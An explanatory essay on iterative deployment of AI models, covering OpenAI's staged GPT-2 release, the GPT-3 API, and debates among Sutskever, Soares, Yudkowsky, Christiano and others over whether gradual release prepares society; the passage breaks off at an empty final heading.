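# Iterative deployment: whether releasing AI models step by step prepares the public for advanced AI

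## What iterative deployment is and how it began

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of increasingly capable AI models, so that the developer and the rest of society can learn from each one before the next arrives. Its supporters usually contrast it with building in secret for years and then releasing one very powerful system. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, has done more than any other developer to shape and argue for the policy.

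The policy matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its early history is about language models, which learn from a very large body of text to predict the next word and can then write, summarize, translate or answer questions. Which models count as frontier changes over time. In February 2019, OpenAI judged GPT-2 too risky to publish, and by the end of that year other developers had released larger models.

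### What "release" can mean

A developer can keep a model to itself. Its staff may use the model for the company's work, which is called internal deployment, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. A limited release gives the model only to chosen partners or vetted users, as the leading laboratories did with some of their strongest models in 2026. With paid access through an application programming interface (API), customers' software sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back, while the model stays on those servers. A public product such as a chatbot offers the same remote access to anyone with a browser. The developer can also publish the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who downloads them and has the necessary hardware can run and alter the model without asking permission.

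*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts these arrangements into six levels, from fully closed to fully open, where "fully open" means publishing the training data and other components along with the weights. Solaiman treats the choice of who gets access as a separate decision, which a developer can combine with most of the intermediate levels. More openness lets more outsiders audit and study a model, but gives the developer less control over misuse.

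Developers also have less control over access than the scheme may suggest. A company can cut off a customer's API access, but it cannot take back model weights that others have downloaded. In 2022 Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman reports that they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Even without a leak, approved users can share their credentials or their screens. Solaiman's survey of systems from 2018 to 2022 shows that language models became more closed after GPT-2. Google and DeepMind were the most likely to keep a model wholly private, while OpenAI was the most likely to restrict access without closing it off.

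Iterative deployment is easy to confuse with staged release, which means releasing one model, or one family of models, in steps by size, feature or group of users. In a staged release, the strongest version already exists when the first step goes out, so what the developer learns along the way can change only whether and how it releases the rest. In iterative deployment, the later models mostly do not exist yet, so lessons from one can change how the developer builds the next. A company can do both by staging the release of each model in a series. OpenAI began with a staged release.

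### GPT-2: one family of models in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages only to predict the next word, yet the model could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent prose. Getting a good sample took a few tries, and the model sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it feared the full model could be used to generate misleading news articles, impersonate people online, and automate the production of abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It therefore released only a much smaller model and the code for generating text from it, and withheld the large model's weights, the training code and the dataset.

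OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also conceded that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the work. It hoped that fewer organizations would be able to publish such a model at first, giving the research community time to discuss what to do about models like it. It promised to return to the question in six months.

OpenAI had not publicly announced a plan for four steps at that point. The term "staged release" came in May, when OpenAI "revised its stance", as MIT Technology Review put it. OpenAI defined staged release as the gradual release of a family of models, meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each stage. The steps are listed below, with size measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

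| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smaller sizes as 117 and 345 million, and some accounts still use those figures. The largest is the "1.5 billion" model.)

Between steps, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each size, how soon others would replicate the model, what uses and misuses it could observe, and how much demand there was for harmless purposes. In May it also published samples of text from all four sizes, about 250,000 for each model and setting, so outsiders could read what the full model wrote six months before they could run it. It also shared the larger versions privately with research partners. By August, OpenAI reported, it had four partners. Cornell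 University was studying whether readers believe machine-written text, the Middlebury Institute's center on terrorism was studying use by extremists, the University of Oregon was studying bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying detection.

In one group of readers in the Cornell research, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples by hand to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72% figure partly reflects human selection. OpenAI said in August that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models.

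By November, findings from the same partnership supported release instead. Readers had rated the credibility of text from three of the model sizes out of 10, and OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. The company cited the small final increase, 0.19 points, as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning is sensible for a single decision, but it has a weakness as a general rule. Each model is compared only with what is already public, so many small steps could add up to a large change without any one of them seeming like a reason to stop.

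Middlebury's researchers showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on a small body of chosen text) to produce propaganda for white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist or anarchist positions. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If one article in a hundred were machine-written and the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, it would raise about five false alarms for every machine-written article it caught. OpenAI concluded that detection would have to be combined with human judgment, data about where a text came from, and public education.

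By November, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but the company had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. This is weak evidence that no misuse occurred, because a developer has no record of how people use a model they have downloaded.

OpenAI released the full model on November 5, and Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported it the same day. By then the delay offered little protection. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule partly to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. Coordination went better than one might have expected, as the developer Hugging Face and a team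 from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington chose to hold back their own larger models for a while. The episode shows very little about whether nine months of notice left the public better prepared for synthetic text, because nobody measured that.

### GPT-3: access that the developer can withdraw

OpenAI released GPT-2's successor differently. On June 11, 2020, it opened an API running models from the GPT-3 family and did not publish the weights. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) noted that the laboratory was now selling a text generator after withholding an earlier one for fear of misuse. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over publication: selling access would pay for research, models this large were too expensive for most small organizations to run, and the company could respond to misuse by narrowing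 or ending access, which it could not do with published weights.

Money was the first reason on that list, so the API was never purely a safety measure. But the third reason addresses the main difficulty with GPT-2. OpenAI began with a private beta, a trial open only to those it admitted, and reviewed each product before it could go live. Reviewers asked who the end users were, how the product might go wrong, and how open-ended it was, since a tool that lets anyone generate unlimited text on any subject is the easiest to abuse. The company said it would cut off uses such as harassment, spam and radicalization. Far more people applied for access than OpenAI admitted. OpenAI (2020) reported that by September it had received tens of thousands of applications and had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products.

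After nearly two years of this, OpenAI published *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The main lesson was that the company had prepared for too few kinds of abuse. Its rules and monitoring had focused on political disinformation and malware, but it then stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

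As a safeguard, OpenAI had capped the length of the text its models would produce, because earlier influence operations had involved people writing long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study with longer output found that the caps made little difference to how often users broke the rules. The company came to suspect that short posts, which amplify a misleading story or draw attention to it, might be the bigger danger. It probably could not have learned this without real users.

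The tests that researchers used at the time also had problems. Many academic benchmarks were too narrow (measuring only gender bias in occupations, for example) or relied on multiple-choice questions, when the harm came from what a model wrote freely. OpenAI built its own measures of toxic output and its own classifiers for forbidden content, then used the classifiers to filter the training text for later models. This is the clearest case in the early record of deployment changing how the company built its next models. It was also a commercial surprise that customers strongly preferred InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions as part of its long-term safety research, over the original.

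This is OpenAI's account of its own policy, and it includes no breakdown of the "hundreds" of cases, though the company said it was still looking into ways to share statistics on incidents. OpenAI admitted that it had at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and had filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have. It also admitted that it had been slow to act on some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy. Its studies of social impact had often raised more questions than they answered. Copywriters and people who summarize documents for a living were already working much faster, and some jobs had disappeared while others had appeared, but OpenAI said it did not have a good understanding of the net effect.

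OpenAI learned a fair amount about misuse from two years of real use but not much about how society was adjusting, partly because of how it had released GPT-3. Most people had no direct access during the private beta, and the company had only recently dropped the waiting list when it published these lessons in March 2022.

### The policy and its two purposes

OpenAI was using the phrase "iterative deployment" by November 2022, when it described the launch of ChatGPT as the latest step in that process. It made the fullest early case for the policy in a February 2023 statement about its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". The statement does not contain the phrase, but it describes a plan to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience of running them in the world, because "a gradual transition to a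 world with AGI is better than a sudden one". OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks themselves, adapt the economy and pass regulation. It would also let people work out what they wanted from the technology while the stakes were still fairly low.

The company said it would significantly change its deployment plans if releasing models came to do more harm than good, for example by empowering malicious actors, disrupting the economy or speeding up an unsafe race. It did not say how it would tell when that had happened.

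Two months later OpenAI wrote that society "must have time to update and adjust" to increasingly capable AI, and this time it tied the idea to iterative deployment by name. The most explicit definition of iterative deployment is in OpenAI's 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*. The post also recast the caution over GPT-2 as the product of an outdated belief in sudden progress. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed that account (Fortune, 2025). The post lists three aims, which are to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. The third is mainly a reason to release models at all, while the first two are reasons to release them in steps, and a release can serve one of those two without serving the other.

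One purpose of iterative deployment is for the developer to learn about safety by watching how people use and abuse a model, fixing what it can, and building the next one differently. A few hundred customers may be enough for this, and the lessons of 2022 are reasonable evidence that it works, at least for models of that strength. The second purpose is to let society adjust, which requires learning by people outside the company, such as voters, teachers, employers, legislators, and the staff of banks and hospitals. They have to come across the models or hear reliable accounts of them, form a roughly correct idea of where the technology is heading, and act on it in time. A private beta does almost nothing for them, however much the developer learns from it. From here on, we focus on this second purpose and whether step-by-step release achieves it.

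## The argument that gradual release lets society adjust

OpenAI has never laid out its case for helping society adjust as a formal argument, but its published statements contain the parts of one. The case rests on five premises:

1. A gradual transition to a world with advanced AI is better than a sudden one.
2. AI capability grows steadily enough for each model to be a useful guide to the next.
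3. Using a model makes people notice what AI can do, and does this better than reading about it.
4. People and institutions turn what they notice into adaptation, and they do so in time.
5. Releasing models does not use up more time than it gives, for example by speeding up the race to build stronger ones.

Most of this argument appears in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's statement of February 2023. Its preference for a gradual transition is premise 1, and its remark that people would "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI systems is premise 3. In support, OpenAI noted that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made planning without experience very difficult. On premise 4, the company wrote only that society would have time to adapt, but the argument also requires society to use that time well.

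OpenAI did not directly assert premise 5, but it promised to change course if the harms of deployment, including a faster race, came to outweigh the benefits. In making that promise, OpenAI was in effect betting that the premise held in 2023.

Premise 2 is clearest in OpenAI's 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*. OpenAI contrasted a "discontinuous world", where AGI arrives in one leap, with a "continuous world", where developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. It adopted iterative deployment because it believed the world was continuous. It also called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, because people who expected sudden leaps thought it was bad for safety, while people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn.

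According to Fortune, Miles Brundage objected to OpenAI's account of GPT-2, saying that the model's cautious release was already fully consistent with iterative deployment. If he is right, a developer can sensibly release in steps without being sure that progress is continuous. The public, however, can prepare for the next model only if the current one gives a fair idea of what it will be like.

The company's chief executive restated the case in April 2026 in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), writing that society has to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of capability, and that this takes time. He also expected the emergent behaviors of AI to become increasingly hard to predict, and treated this as a reason to deploy iteratively. It is a good reason for a developer to watch its models closely. But it weakens premise 2 for a school or a bank trying to plan ahead, because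 today's model is a worse guide to a less predictable successor.

### Who has to adjust

The premises are stronger for some groups than for others. Adjusting is easiest for ordinary users, who can try a public model the day it comes out, learn where it makes mistakes, and change their habits with little effort. Premise 3 is close to obviously true for them, and they do not need much foresight.

To plan their careers, workers need to know more than what current models can do. A translator can learn from an afternoon with a model that it does part of her job. But if she decides to retrain, she has to guess what models will be able to do when she finishes, perhaps two years later. Her plans therefore depend heavily on progress being steady.

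Officials can try a chatbot as easily as anyone else, and they also hear from voters who have tried one. They have difficulty with premise 4 because a law must be drafted, win a majority and have an agency to enforce it, and several new models may come out in the meantime.

Altman wrote that as models get better at cybersecurity, defenders need to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. A public release lets them do this, but it also gives attackers the model on the same day, so a limited release that gives defenders a head start may serve them better. Altman's other example was a model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen, which would call for countermeasures that work against any pathogen. The people who build those countermeasures need money and a credible warning, and public access to a chatbot does little to provide either. Altman accepted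 that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some of its users' "empowerment" for more resilience.

### What a gradual transition buys

Premise 1 is the least disputed of the five, but it holds only under certain conditions. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025) gives some idea of how much a slow transition helps workers. It models a labor market in which people change occupations slowly, using 15 groups of occupations and rates of movement between them from US survey data. Under gradual adoption, the chance to move to other work makes up for about half of the wage loss in the affected occupations. In a faster scenario, where AI adoption reaches the scale of earlier automation by 2030, wages in the most exposed occupations fall sharply and recover gradually, and moving makes up for only about a third of the relative loss during the transition.

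On those figures, for every $100 of lost wages, workers would be left with a net loss of about $50 in the gradual case and $67 in the fast one. The workers in the model look ahead when they choose jobs, so they gain from better options elsewhere before most of the wage effects arrive. Real workers can do this only if they have a reasonable idea of what is coming, so part of the estimated benefit of gradual change assumes that they do.

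A steady rise in AI capability may not produce a steady transition. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) mathematically models firms that combine people and machines, with AI improving along a continuous path. Firms replace people gradually where a certain function is concave along that path (its slope keeps falling) and suddenly where it is convex (its slope keeps rising). In one worked example, only the AI's ability to coordinate improves, and the function goes from concave to convex. In such a case, unemployment could rise slowly for a while and then spike.

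This is theory with numbers chosen for illustration, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely a spike is. It does show that gradual growth in capability does not guarantee gradual effects. A country that went through the slow part of such a path might conclude that it was coping well and plan for slow change to continue.

Extra time helps only if people use it for something that still works when the danger arrives. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that AI able to speed up its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even if the transition began slowly, it expected it to go "pretty quickly in the final stages". If so, the slow years are useful mainly for building things that last, such as a competent regulator, secure software or an agreement between governments. Homework rules written for the chatbots of 2023 would probably not help much. Extra time also does little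 good if people who want to misuse a technology adapt to it faster than everyone else.

Someone can fully accept premise 1 and still not want to release the next model, because releasing models gradually is only one way to try to get a gradual transition. A release policy determines what outsiders can see and use, but the developer may be moving much faster internally. Another approach is to slow development itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, called for legislation that would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors and would govern the pace of frontier development. He recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build a stronger one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic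 adopted a 14-day version for itself and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would combine the two approaches. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposed requiring developers to keep a model in public use for at least 90 days before it may help build its successor, partly because this would get the public and governments to pay attention. The rule would also ease the worry behind premise 5, because each release would come with a delay. As Patel recognized, the rule would have to bind the whole industry, or a company that followed it could fall behind one that did not.

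### Why Sutskever came to favor showing people the AI

Ilya Sutskever moved towards incremental deployment after holding nearly the opposite position. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, then founded Safe Superintelligence, which had raised $3 billion by the time of *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). The company planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without releasing weaker products on the way.

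In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Patel asked whether this was still the plan, and Sutskever answered "Maybe." He still saw merit in it, because a company that sells products has to join a "rat race" that forces it to make difficult trade-offs. But he also said that over the past year he had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance", and that this might change his company's plans.

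His reason was that powerful AI is very hard to imagine, so developers have to show it to people. He compared this to a young person in a conversation about being old and frail, who can try to picture it but does not get very far. He thought that most people who work on AI cannot imagine future systems either. In his view, an essay about what AI will do may be interesting, but watching an AI do it is "incomparable".

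This is the best statement of premise 3 from anyone at a leading laboratory, and it deserves some extra weight because it counts against the plan Sutskever had built his company on. But it still rests on plausible predictions rather than evidence. He predicted that as AI becomes visibly more powerful, fierce competitors will start to collaborate on safety, governments and the public will want to do something, and AI companies will become "much more paranoid".

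His reasoning also gives less support to releasing weak models than it may seem to. Sutskever said that current AI does not feel powerful because it makes mistakes, and that people who look at it find it hard to imagine future AI. If researchers who use these models every day cannot picture their successors, access to the current model will probably not be enough for the rest of the public to do so. On this account, seeing a model that is already powerful would help, but by then there may be less time to respond. People can also become so familiar with AI that new releases affect them less. Early in the same interview, Patel remarked on how normal the gradual arrival of AI felt, and Sutskever replied that people get used to things pretty fast.

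He also said that even after a straight shot, a company would release its superintelligence gradually, and that the open question was what it should release first. That would be a staged release of a system that already exists. The public would get some time with it, but would have had no practice with weaker systems from that company.

### Soares's objection that the sharp change comes anyway

Before publishing *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman sent a draft to Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. Soares commented on the draft line by line. He later published his comments next to the final text, adding blunter versions of those he thought Altman had missed the point of.

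Soares thought a slower transition sounded nice in principle and did not dispute that it would be safer. He disagreed mainly with premise 2. He expected a sharp change at some point in AI development whether or not companies had already deployed weaker systems, so he doubted that deployment would give people and institutions time to understand and adapt.

The draft also claimed that deploying less powerful versions would reduce the number of situations in which humanity has only one chance to get things right. Soares thought that reducing them would take much more than continuously deploying weak systems, and that no leading organization was on course to do what else was needed. If a system behaves well while it is too weak to do serious damage, people may learn little about how it will behave once it is strong enough to do so.

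He attacked premise 5 as well. He suspected that the policy was a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable, which he considered bad for everyone. On this view, stopping that work would give the world more time, while continued deployment reduces it. He argued that after a stop, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to do (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers intend), such as studying the inner workings of existing models.

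Soares also found OpenAI's promise to change its plans too vague to understand and asked for more detail. In the published version, OpenAI said it would change its plans "around continuous deployment", which clarified what would change but not when.

A defender of iterative deployment can reply that Soares, as he said himself, mostly stated his expectation of a sharp change here and did not argue for it. Whether progress has been smooth depends partly on how it is measured, which later sections discuss. The defender can also point out that studying existing models in private could teach developers what they would otherwise learn from deployment, but would teach voters, employers and legislators almost nothing.

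Altman expected the final stages to go quickly, and Soares agreed. They disagree mainly about whether the experience people gain with weak systems will still be useful once that happens. People would be partly prepared even for a short final stage if the dangerous systems resemble their predecessors, but years of good experience might make people overconfident if they don't.

### Yudkowsky's argument that there is no fire alarm

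Soares's argument depends on a sharp change, but MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky made one that would apply even if progress were perfectly smooth. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay containing his argument five years before ChatGPT.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley. They had groups of three students complete questionnaires in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of the eight groups did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, while students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded 10% of the time. The usual explanation is that each person tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only other people who look calm.

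Smoke from under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, yet people leave the building when an alarm goes off. Yudkowsky's explanation is that an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He claimed that no advance in AI short of a working AGI would have this effect. There would be plenty of signs that AGI was coming, but people could always argue about what they meant.

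Yudkowsky gave several reasons. Even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Researchers judge the distance to a goal by how hard their current work feels, and it always feels hard because experts are paid to work on what is still difficult. Meanwhile, their tools improve. Yudkowsky guessed that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field of neural networks had barely managed five years earlier.

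People also discount each achievement once it has happened. Some had expected that a computer would need progress towards AGI to beat the world chess champion. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, the victory mainly showed that excellent chess required less general intelligence than they had thought. Critics can say of any later achievement that the task was easier than expected, and they will sometimes be right.

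His evidence that experts had no settled view of the timing included a survey of machine learning researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do all occupations within 121 years, but a 50% chance that they could do every task within 44. Readers of the essay pointed out that the researchers asked about occupations had first given dates for several particular jobs, and may have made their last estimate later to be consistent with those answers. The gap is still good evidence that the forecasts were unstable, but weaker evidence that the researchers had not thought about the matter at all.

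Yudkowsky did not dispute premise 1, and his argument works even if premise 2 is true. He accepted part of premise 3, that people may notice every new ability of every new model. But he denied that noticing would become a shared recognition of danger, or that recognition would lead to competent action. To support the second denial, he proposed a "law of continued failure", under which a country careless enough to use a nine-digit number as the password to everyone's bank account will not suddenly become competent after the next big leak. On this view, institutions that handle early AI badly will also handle advanced AI badly.

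This objection is weaker for some kinds of adjustment than for others. A bank can fix its software and a teacher can redesign an exam without waiting for most people to agree that AGI is near. Yudkowsky was writing about people who put off work on alignment, and his argument extends most naturally to decisions that require many people to act together, such as a treaty or a law limiting development. It is therefore a more serious problem for officials than for users or many security teams.

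A defender can also say that his historical cases partly support openness. Most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima because governments had built them in secret, and iterative deployment is an attempt to avoid that. But secrecy does not explain why Fermi and Wright were wrong about their own work. Although release can bring the public closer to what the developers know, it cannot give the public better foresight than the developers have.

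One reader of the essay pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drilled them as children, and suggested that a society could likewise choose an AI capability in advance, agree on what to do when a model reaches it, and practice the response. The threshold could work even if it were somewhat arbitrary. Releasing models would let outsiders check whether one had reached the threshold, but would not be enough to create such an alarm.

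In the essay, Yudkowsky also predicted that when AGI was almost complete, prestigious heads of AI research groups would still be dismissing fears of human extinction as a distraction. In November 2026 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading laboratories, wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities in domain after domain and that developers needed to slow down. If AGI is now close, the prediction was wrong about at least one such person. Amodei nevertheless rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and Patel answered his proposal by asking for more public release while Anthropic was holding back its newest models. Both men think the situation is urgent, but they disagree about whether the public should have the next model.

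## What would make a release a leap

The second premise, that each model is a useful guide to the next, fails if AI advances in leaps. But "leap" can mean several things: a new model is far better than the last one, the public suddenly gets access to something it never had, people start using AI in a new way, or people change their minds about what AI can do. Any of these can happen without the others.

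Suppose a company makes a model that reads X-rays. Its error rate has fallen slowly for years, and in January a new training method halves it. The company keeps the new model to itself, so only ability has jumped. In June the company puts the model on sale. Access jumps, but hardly any hospitals buy it, because insurers won't pay. Use jumps in October, when the insurers change their rules and half the country's hospitals start using the same model at the same price within weeks. Public beliefs jump only in December, when most patients learn about the model from a television documentary, after it has already read many of their scans.

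A release policy directly controls only access. By releasing often, a developer can keep the models available to the public close to the ones it has internally, but insurers, employers and journalists strongly influence what happens next. Evidence about one kind of leap is therefore weak evidence about the others. A smooth curve of test scores is evidence about ability, but it does not show that the public had time to adjust. A public shock may also follow years of smooth progress that few people were watching.

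### Measuring a leap in years

Nearly every new model beats the last one, so a leap in ability has to mean beating the trend. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in the history of technology to judge how likely they are in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came:

discontinuity in years = (observed value − value the trend predicted) ÷ earlier yearly rate of progress

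In AI Impacts' example, a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, so the trend predicts 610 today. If a new invention takes it to 800, it is 190 above the trend, which at 2 a year is a discontinuity of 95 years. The group calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100. It calls one "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value seems well outside any plausible continuation, which is a matter of judgment.

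When progress is exponential, one can do the same calculation by counting doublings. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that the power of explosives per unit of weight, relative to TNT, rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, or one doubling every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, reached about 4,500, a little over 11 doublings above 2. At the old rate, those doublings would have taken about 5,600 years. Using more detailed data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years.

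The answer depends heavily on the shape of the earlier trend. A straight line through the same rounded figures would put nuclear weapons about 3 million years early. Every trend that AI Impacts tried for explosives put them more than 3,000 years early, so the choice of trend hardly matters there. It matters much more for the *Great Eastern*, a 19th-century steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace finds that it was about 400 years early if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But warship sizes had followed a curve that kept getting steeper, and against that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

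The choice of measure can also make a leap disappear. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts estimates that each extra early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT itself. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of the bomb, and there is too little price history to calculate a discontinuity. Still, there is no sign that nuclear weapons suddenly made explosive power cheaper. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that leaps might be uncommon in measures people care a lot about, because people look hard for ways to improve them and usually find plenty of small improvements.

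AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity of more than ten years, and 15 had a large one. AI Impacts counted 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, but in many cases the trend before the jump was too unclear for the jump to mean much. Only ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust, and about a third of the trends contained at least one such discontinuity. The ten events included the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic.

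A third is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends they thought likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately examined 50 technologies and found "big" discontinuities in 12. It includes a guess that about four would count as large and robust, with the caveat that even this might be too many. Large jumps therefore seem uncommon, but not rare enough to rule one out for AI.

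Two of the study's trends came from AI. The ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018. Neither did image-recognition error rates with AlexNet in 2012, although the researchers had only two years of earlier results for comparison. This is not very reassuring, because ten years is a high threshold for AI. If a model arrived two years early, AI Impacts would not count it as even a moderate discontinuity, but a school system halfway through a three-year plan would have lost most of its time. The formula works just as well for jumps of a few months, so one can apply it to current models.

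A discontinuity can also be predictable. The first intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union tested in 1957, cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Grace points out that rocket speeds had been rising faster than plane speeds, and that a ballistic missile has to be extremely fast to cross an ocean at all. Anyone who followed rocket speeds could have seen the jump coming. Knowing which trend to watch may help people prepare more than smooth progress does.

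### Smooth progress can be very fast

An economic transformation could be continuous and still leave people very little time. Researchers use the term "takeoff" for the period in which AI goes from having little influence on the world to having an overwhelming amount. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) argued that a slow takeoff was more likely than a fast one. Under his widely used definition, a takeoff is slow if world economic output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, output would double over an eight-year period before it first doubles over a two-year period.

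World output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years. Even in a "slow" takeoff, it could double in four years, which takes growth of 19% a year. As AI Impacts notes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom instead used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, and "moderate" for one that lasts months or years. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that people who say "slow" in Christiano's sense mean "smooth", and that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time.

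*Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but so steep that nobody would want to ski down it. In the model it describes, the researcher Tom Davidson estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would be well beyond human level within another year. A translator who started a two-year course at the beginning of those three years would have about a year in her new job before AI could do that too.

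*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that smooth growth in AI can fail Christiano's test, because AI may be too small a part of the economy to show up in total output until late. Suppose that AI produces a thousandth of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. After two years, total output is up by only 16%, so a finance ministry that watched only total output would have seen very little of AI's growth. Total output then rises by 80% in the third year and more than fivefold in the fourth. This fails the test because total output begins its first one-year doubling early in the third year, before it has completed a doubling over any four-year period.

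Christiano's main reason for expecting a slow takeoff is that anyone who can build a very powerful system could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and the worse one would already be extremely useful. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. The steps from monkeys to chimpanzees and from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to science and nuclear weapons. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies work directly on making their products useful. He therefore expected usefulness to rise smoothly, but he accepted that features of a technology often change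 rapidly when nobody is trying to improve them.

Under iterative deployment, customers may see steady gains in the writing and coding help they pay for and still be surprised by an ability that no developer was aiming for. If harmful abilities are often unintended side effects, steady improvement in the product is a poor guide to when they will appear.

### OpenAI's argument from a continuous world

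OpenAI's March 2025 document, *How we think about safety and alignment*, bases its case for iterative deployment on the belief that AI develops continuously. OpenAI had once pictured a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. Developers could then only use weaker systems to practice for that moment, by treating them more cautiously than they seemed to require. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that in such a continuous world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

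For step-by-step releases to prepare the public for advanced AI, models have to grow steadily more useful, successive models have to resemble each other in the ways that matter for safety, and the public has to experience the growth as gradual. The last condition depends partly on how often developers release models, since even perfectly smooth growth reaches the public in large steps if releases are two years apart.

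Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a similar doubt in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor, and he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would differ so little. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, so its best replies to critics have to come mostly from the document itself.

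### Whether predictable progress is safe

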